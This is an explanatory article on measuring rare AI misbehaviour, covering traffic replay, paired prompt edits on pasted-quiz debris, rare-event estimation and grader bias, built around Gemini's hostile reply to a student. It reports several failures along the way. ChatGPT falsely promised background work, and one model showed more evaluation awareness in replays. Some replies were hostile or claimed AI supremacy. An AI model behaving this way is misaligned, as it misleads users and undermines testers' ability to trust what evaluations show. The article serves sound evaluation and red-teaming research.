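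The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a shorter track record. When the researchers applied it to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. They already knew about the behaviour, so this shows only that the audit can detect one fairly common failure. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. If the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out any that are more common than about one in 35,000 replies.

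### Later use at OpenAI

OpenAI now uses the method for new models, though it has published few further checks. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5's conversations were replayed with GPT-5.5 itself. This measures how faithful the replay is, not how well the method predicts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

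Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because files and websites change and an untested model could do real damage. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning contained signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 2.8% on the same replayed tasks, so part of the gap comes from Astra itself. A replay does not always look real to the model, but this should matter less for a pasted quiz, which needs no tools. In the main study, simulated chats looked about as test-like to GPT-5.2 as real ones.

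### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so its researchers also tried the method on WildChat. They replaced the last reply in 100,000 conversations with replies from newer models and graded them the same way. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

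That is better than one might expect from messages two or three years old, though some of the estimates behind the average were far off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat estimates for five models were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate. If the estimate was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to about 110. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

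Outsiders also cannot see most commercial models' full reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a model knew that a statement was false. When the researchers hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning should matter even less for openly hostile or senseless replies, which anyone can recognise from the text.

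Replaying public conversations allows comparisons between companies' models, which private data does not. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Anthropic's tool Petri, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios about serious risks, while WildChat consists largely of brief everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

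For research on debris, WildChat's openness may matter more than the accuracy of its rates. A researcher could search it for pasted quizzes, replay only those conversations with several companies' models, and publish the replies with the exact prompts. OpenAI reports only totals from its private data, so outsiders cannot check whether a strange reply followed a messy prompt.

However, WildChat's conversations are mostly short. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The Michigan student had sent 20 messages when Gemini told him to die. If the length of the conversation contributed to that reply, few WildChat prefixes would reproduce the conditions.

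### Finding failures from users' reactions

Deployment simulation depends on someone or something recognising a bad reply. A method that OpenAI published in January 2026 relies on users' reactions for this. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how language models read past ChatGPT conversations and look for users whose mood gets worse. The models do not need a list of failures to look for. They then judge whether ChatGPT caused the change, and software groups similar cases.

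In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows. A grader who saw only that reply might have found nothing wrong with it, but the user later complained that all their data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. A worsening mood is therefore a useful place to start looking for violations, but not a reliable sign of one. If, hypothetically, 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. In the other 98%, the user would be upset about something other than a violation. The method therefore relies heavily on the judges. On a set of examples labelled by experts, GPT-5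 was a better judge than OpenAI's older models o3 and o1.

The method could catch some effects of pasted text that an ordinary grader would miss. Suppose a model is asked to edit an email and adds the user's remark about oat milk to it. A grader who doesn't know which words the user typed might find the result odd but harmless. If the user writes back "why is that in there?", the mistake becomes obvious.

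This method works only if the user notices the mistake and mentions it. Someone who sends the email without rereading it leaves no sign of a problem. The Gemini transcript also ends with the hostile reply, before any reaction from the student. A system that looked only for a worsening mood would have found nothing, although a judge that read the reply itself would almost certainly have caught it. The method also works only after release, when at least one person has already received the bad reply.

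The judge catches some problems by luck. Sheahan describes a user who asked for help with a message begging someone for a gift card, which looked like a possible romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because the pleas sounded distressed, but the distress was part of the message, not a reaction to ChatGPT.

Developers can use user reactions to choose which conversations to replay. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, had Astra answer them, and checked whether it repeated the errors. Google could do this with prompts that have led to hostile replies, although a failure that depends on a rare random sample might not recur even if nobody had fixed it.

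### Replaying pasted quizzes

The main advantage of replay for testing copy-paste debris is that nobody has to think of the debris in advance. The new model receives the fused words, blank lines and button labels where the user left them, except where privacy edits changed the text. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before the study, which could alter a pasted page header containing a student's name or a quiz question about a named person.

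The sample also leaves out some conversations where debris is likely to be common. The study excluded conversations with attached files, and the replay for GPT-5.6 excluded conversations with images, so neither would include a student's screenshot of a quiz. The main study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data. It covered only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and a faster model might handle a messy paste differently.

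Timing could matter too. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes many universities' winter holidays. The real rates came from two weeks in March, when more students were probably pasting quizzes. The researchers mention seasonal changes as a possible source of error, and they found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

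A bigger limitation is that the study measured how often misbehaviour occurred without tracing its causes. The category closest to Gemini's reply is harassment, which covers abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group. The definition does not exclude abuse that the user asked for, such as an insulting message to a former partner, so the rate of 63.4 per 100,000 may overstate unprovoked abuse. The category also does not distinguish between prompts by their form. If debris doubled the rate of unprovoked abuse, the increase could be hard to detect among the requested cases.

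OpenAI could learn more from the same data by marking the prefixes that contain quiz debris and reporting their rates separately. A higher rate among them would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that debris was the cause, because people who paste quizzes also differ from other users in what they ask and how long they chat. Only replaying the same prefix with and without the debris could isolate its effect.

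Replay would still miss very rare replies. OpenAI says its approach cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Replaying more conversations helps if the failure depends on an unusual prompt. But if the same prompt almost always gets a normal reply, generating only one new reply to each prefix will probably miss the failure too. Even if the Gemini conversation were in the sample, the new model would probably answer the quiz normally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a way to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt without generating a huge number of replies. This method could supplement replay for prompts that already look suspicious.

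## How to test whether debris causes a rare reply

Replaying traffic shows how often a model misbehaves, but not which part of a prompt causes it. To find out, researchers can make a paired edit (two versions of one prompt that differ in a single respect) and send each version many times. Measuring a drop in accuracy this way takes relatively few attempts, but testing for a reply as rare as Gemini's takes hundreds of thousands.

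### Versions of one prompt

Suppose researchers have a real conversation that ends with a pasted quiz, such as the one that led to Gemini's hostile reply. They could prepare the last message in four versions:

- The raw paste keeps every character, including the blank lines, the point value and "Listen".
- The cleaned copy has only the quiz statements, each with "True" and "False" as separate options.
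- The filler version has neutral text in place of the debris, with the same number of tokens.
- The harmless version keeps the debris but replaces the subject of ageing and abuse with something like tides.

| Comparison | What a higher rate of hostile replies to the raw paste would rule out |
|---|---|
| Raw paste and cleaned copy | The debris makes no difference |
| Raw paste and filler | Any extra text of that length has the same effect |
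| Raw paste and harmless version | The debris has the same effect whatever the topic |

Each version is easy to get wrong. The cleaned copy should keep both quiz items, even though the student probably copied one by accident, because removing an item would change the task as well as the debris. Any filler can affect the reply, even if its words are irrelevant, so it would be safer to use several. For the harmless version, the researchers would have to change the topic in all 20 messages and in Gemini's earlier answers. If a language model does the rewriting, someone should check that it hasn't tidied up the debris.

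The researchers should also send the versions in random order. A company may update a hosted model during the test, and if all the raw pastes went first, the update could look like an effect of the debris.

### Crossing debris with topic

If the harmless version gets fewer hostile replies than the raw paste, the original topic might lead to hostile replies with or without debris. Adding a clean quiz about tides helps test this by giving a two-by-two design, with two topics that each appear with and without debris.

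The table shows three possible results as hostile replies per 100,000 (all invented).

| What matters | Tides, clean | Tides, debris | Abuse, clean | Abuse, debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Topic | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the combination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The interaction is the effect of debris on the abuse quiz minus its effect on the tides quiz. In the bottom row it is (3 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 2, and in the other rows it is 0. A test that used only the tides quiz would show no effect of debris in the bottom row, however many replies it included.

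Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) found such a combination in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. A question about future technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list.

The researchers need to decide in advance whether to compare differences or ratios. If debris raised the rate from 1 to 3 for tides and from 2 to 6 for abuse, the difference would be larger for abuse, but the rate would triple in both cases.

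Real pastes vary in more than two respects, so a larger study could also vary the length of the conversation, the course platform and the position of the debris. It could follow the approach of *Propensity Inference*, in which Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's environment affected unsanctioned behaviour. They used Bayesian generalised linear models, a form of regression that can estimate many effects at once, along with their uncertainty.

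They also guarded against circular analysis. In a debris study, it would be circular to suspect "Listen" because two hostile replies followed it, and then count the same two replies as evidence that it causes hostility. Researchers would have to test that suspicion on new replies.

### How many replies it takes

If a prompt gets a hostile reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent replies is:

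P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this reaches 95% at about 300,000 replies. But seeing one hostile reply does not reveal its cause. For that, the researchers must compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the number of replies they need for each version is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish a rate of 3 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000, they need 7.84 × 0.00004 / 0.0000000004, or about 780,000 replies per version. They would expect about 24 hostile replies to the raw paste and 8 to the cleaned copy.

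A stronger effect is easier to detect. If debris raised the rate tenfold, from 1 to 10 in 100,000, about 110,000 replies per version would be enough. But if the rates were 1 and 3 in ten million, which is just as plausible for Gemini, the researchers would need 78 million per version.

The interaction is harder to measure because all four rates are uncertain. At the rates in the bottom row of the table, measuring it takes about 1.2 million replies per version, or 4.7 million in total.

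Ordinary accuracy needs far fewer. Suppose debris turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a net loss of two points. If *b* and *c* are these two shares, the number of question pairs is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

This gives about 1,600 pairs. If the researchers used different questions for each version, they would need about 6,500 questions per version to tell 80% accuracy from 78%. Pairing helps because most questions are equally easy or hard in both versions. It helps little with hostile replies, which almost never occur in both versions of a pair.

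Collecting the 780,000 replies from many prompts is better for estimating how often hostile replies occur in general, while collecting them all from one prompt is better for explaining a known case. Suppose one quiz paste in 10,000 gets a hostile reply 10% of the time and the others never do, for an average rate of 1 in 100,000. If researchers sent 1,000 pastes 780 times each, they would have only about a 10% chance of including a paste that can get a hostile reply. If they sent 780,000 different pastes once each, they would include about 78 such pastes and expect about eight hostile replies.

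### Paired edits on WildChat prompts

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment for *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026. Their pipeline, CHIVE, starts with real prompts, mostly from WildChat, and has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
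3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 replies to each version. Another model answers the same yes/no question about every reply.
4. A judge scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Both cases show that a few words can change a reply a lot, though neither involves debris.

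When another model compared the pipeline's edited prompts with the originals, it flagged about 10% for changing more than one thing. In a separate check, about 10% of the effects did not recur when an agent made the same kind of edit again. Someone removing debris by hand could also change more than one thing, for instance by correcting the student's spelling.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether one can predict an edit's effect without running it. Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with three tools for reading a model's activations than with the transcript alone. Training a model on the results of earlier edits helped it predict changes in its own behaviour, but a second model trained on the same results predicted them equally well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special insight into why it behaves as it does. For now, running the edit gives better evidence than asking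 Gemini or inspecting its activations.

CHIVE can't investigate rare replies because it covers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of a prompt's replies. A batch of 30 replies would include a one-in-100,000 reply only about 0.03% of the time. The upper length limit described earlier would almost certainly exclude the Gemini conversation too.

The paper lists Opus at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, comparing two versions of a 40-token quiz question, with 780,000 answers of 50 tokens to each, would cost about $2,300. Putting a 5,000-token conversation before the question would add about $39,000, or about $3,900 if the provider stores the repeated part. AI companies and some university groups could afford this, but Google may no longer offer the version of Gemini that produced the reply.

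### Estimating a rare rate with fewer replies

Several methods reduce the number of replies, but they do not all measure the same thing. How often a failure occurs in use depends on two numbers:

rate in use = share of messages with this kind of prompt × chance of the failure per message

If a prompt gets a hostile reply 1% of the time, but only one message in a million resembles it, such prompts produce one hostile reply per 100 million messages.

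Importance sampling, the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimates the chance per message. Angell, Singhal and colleagues first make an unsafe copy of a model by pushing its activations towards harmful replies. They sample *k* replies from the copy, then correct for having made harmful ones more likely:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

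Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, *p* is the reply's probability under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the copy. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and each was 10,000 times more likely under the copy than under the original. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

In tests on open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and 500 replies were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so only Google could use it on Gemini. It also depends on the copy producing the right kind of failure. A copy that readily explains how to commit fraud may rarely insult a student, so 500 replies would probably miss the insults.

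The estimates changed surprisingly much when the researchers reworded a request without trying to trick the model. They estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a shorter wording that used "belittle", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, and the requests were harmful to begin with. But if synonyms can have such an effect, it is plausible that debris could also multiply a tiny rate many times over.

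Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using the unsafe copy of the model. Their software pauses the original model partway through writing many replies and groups the unfinished replies by how they seem to be developing. It duplicates replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, then adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its share of the probability. The resulting estimate is correct on average.

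The savings are modest. For toxic stories with a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best published setting needed slightly less than half as many replies as direct sampling, which would reduce 780,000 to about 360,000. A poor setting needed more replies than direct sampling. For anomalous outputs, one advantage is that researchers can reuse the replies if they later widen the definition of a failure, for example from threats to any contempt for the user. With importance sampling, the unsafe copy may have produced too few of the newly included replies.

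Both methods deal with one prompt at a time. Forecasting covers a whole population of prompts, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest ones. They estimate each prompt's chance *p* of producing the failure and convert it to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the method fits a line to the top ten scores and extends it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 49 for the riskiest of 100,000.

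When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts reflect realistic frequencies only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. In these experiments, Claude wrote the prompts, which were instructions for AI assistants and requests for dangerous substances. A developer could instead take a random sample of pasted quizzes from its own traffic, estimate the risk of each with and without debris, and compare the two forecasts.

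### Searching for rare replies

Search methods look for prompts that cause failures, but mostly don't show how often those failures would occur in realistic use. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from the non-profit lab Transluce, lists more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open models. In one, the model Inkling answered a question about cleaning grout and then suggested an intimate session with the user. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an ethics question written in English.

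After each search, the researchers sampled many new replies to measure how often the behaviour occurred. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%, but they apply only to prompts the search had selected. They don't measure how often a real user would send such a prompt.

The catalogue could still supply good cases for paired edits. For example, the ethics question that got a Russian reply had bullet points and tags such as "scenario" and "task" around its parts. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the model switched language, but anyone with the open model could remove the tags and count the Russian replies.

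Transluce has also trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a very rare behaviour gives such an agent too few successes to learn from. The lab therefore rewards the agent using the propensity bound (PRBO), which changes more smoothly. According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much the replies meet a written description. Because the agents choose prompts for their effect, their success rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs among users.

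Rahn and colleagues use more realistic prompts. They search for categories of prompts instead of single prompts, using generators trained on public data such as WildChat, and then test many varied examples from each category. A category like "quiz items with interface text" would be broad enough to count in real traffic, which would provide the missing figure for its share of messages. Their published examples combine topics, languages and formats, but none involves copy-paste debris.

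Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* cites Gemini's hostile reply as a reason for its method. The method compares a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and exaggerates the difference while the model writes. This can reveal replies that post-training made slightly more likely, but it also changes how often they occur, so developers would have to sample the ordinary model to find out whether users are likely to see them.

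### How the grader can create an effect

1.5 million replies are too many for people to read, so a language model has to grade them, and debris might affect the grader too. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this with 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. Four models judged whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added noise and asked the models again.

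The table shows how many verdicts changed when they put typing errors in about 30% of words.

| Judge | From neutral to biased | From biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The three smaller judges found more bias in noisy text, although its meaning had not changed. The small difference for GPT-5.4 could be chance. "Biased" means only that the judge rated the answer as favouring one person, and Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the choice matched a stereotype. The noise was also in the text being judged. In a debris experiment it would be mainly in the prompt shown to the grader, and the reply itself could be fluent, as Gemini's hostile reply was.

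Even a very good grader could produce a false result, because real cases are so rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 normal replies to the cleaned copy. Among 780,000 replies, it would raise 78 false alarms, compared with about eight real hostile replies at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If seeing debris in the prompt doubled the grader's error rate, the same number of replies to the raw paste would produce 156 false alarms. The debris would then appear to cause many more hostile replies, even if the model behaved identically in both cases.

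The simplest protection is to show the grader the reply without the prompt. If the grader needs the question to recognise a senseless answer, researchers can show it the cleaned prompt with replies to both versions. People can then read the few hundred flagged replies without knowing which version each came from. To measure what the grader misses, the researchers can hide some known hostile replies among the normal ones. Ryu and colleagues also recommend testing a grader on several kinds of mild noise at once, because testing one kind at a time understated the problem for the weaker graders.

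Grader errors matter more in an automated search, because the search finds whatever the grader will accept. An early grader for *WeirdChat* counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as advice to self-harm. *WeirdChat* therefore had people review the results and revised the grading rules over several rounds.

### Consequences for red-teaming

Red-teamers should keep the raw text of a paste, including invisible characters. Many ordinary steps can change it, such as copying it through a spreadsheet, trimming spaces or asking a language model to format the test set. Saving the exact input also lets other researchers repeat the test.

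The debris should come from several platforms, because a model could handle one platform's strings well and fail on another's. A test set built only from Brightspace pages would include "Listen" and "Question 16 options:" but not the timers and curriculum codes from Wayground. Browsers and phones may also copy the same page differently, so real pastes are better than typed imitations. Each paste needs a matching copy with the debris removed. Some pairs should appear late in long conversations on unpleasant topics, since a single quiz question about tides would miss an interaction like the one in the two-by-two table.

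The famous transcript is now a poor test for new models because their training data probably includes it and articles about it. A polite reply may show only that the model has seen this example. Red-teamers could write new versions with the same structure but different course material, and leave them unpublished.

Developers should report common shifts and rare failures separately, because a single robustness score would hide the rare failures. For example, they might report that debris changed 5% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right in 1,600 pairs. They would then give the number of hostile replies to each version, the number of prompts, and the number of replies per prompt. If none of 300,000 replies to different, randomly chosen pastes were hostile, they could put the rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.
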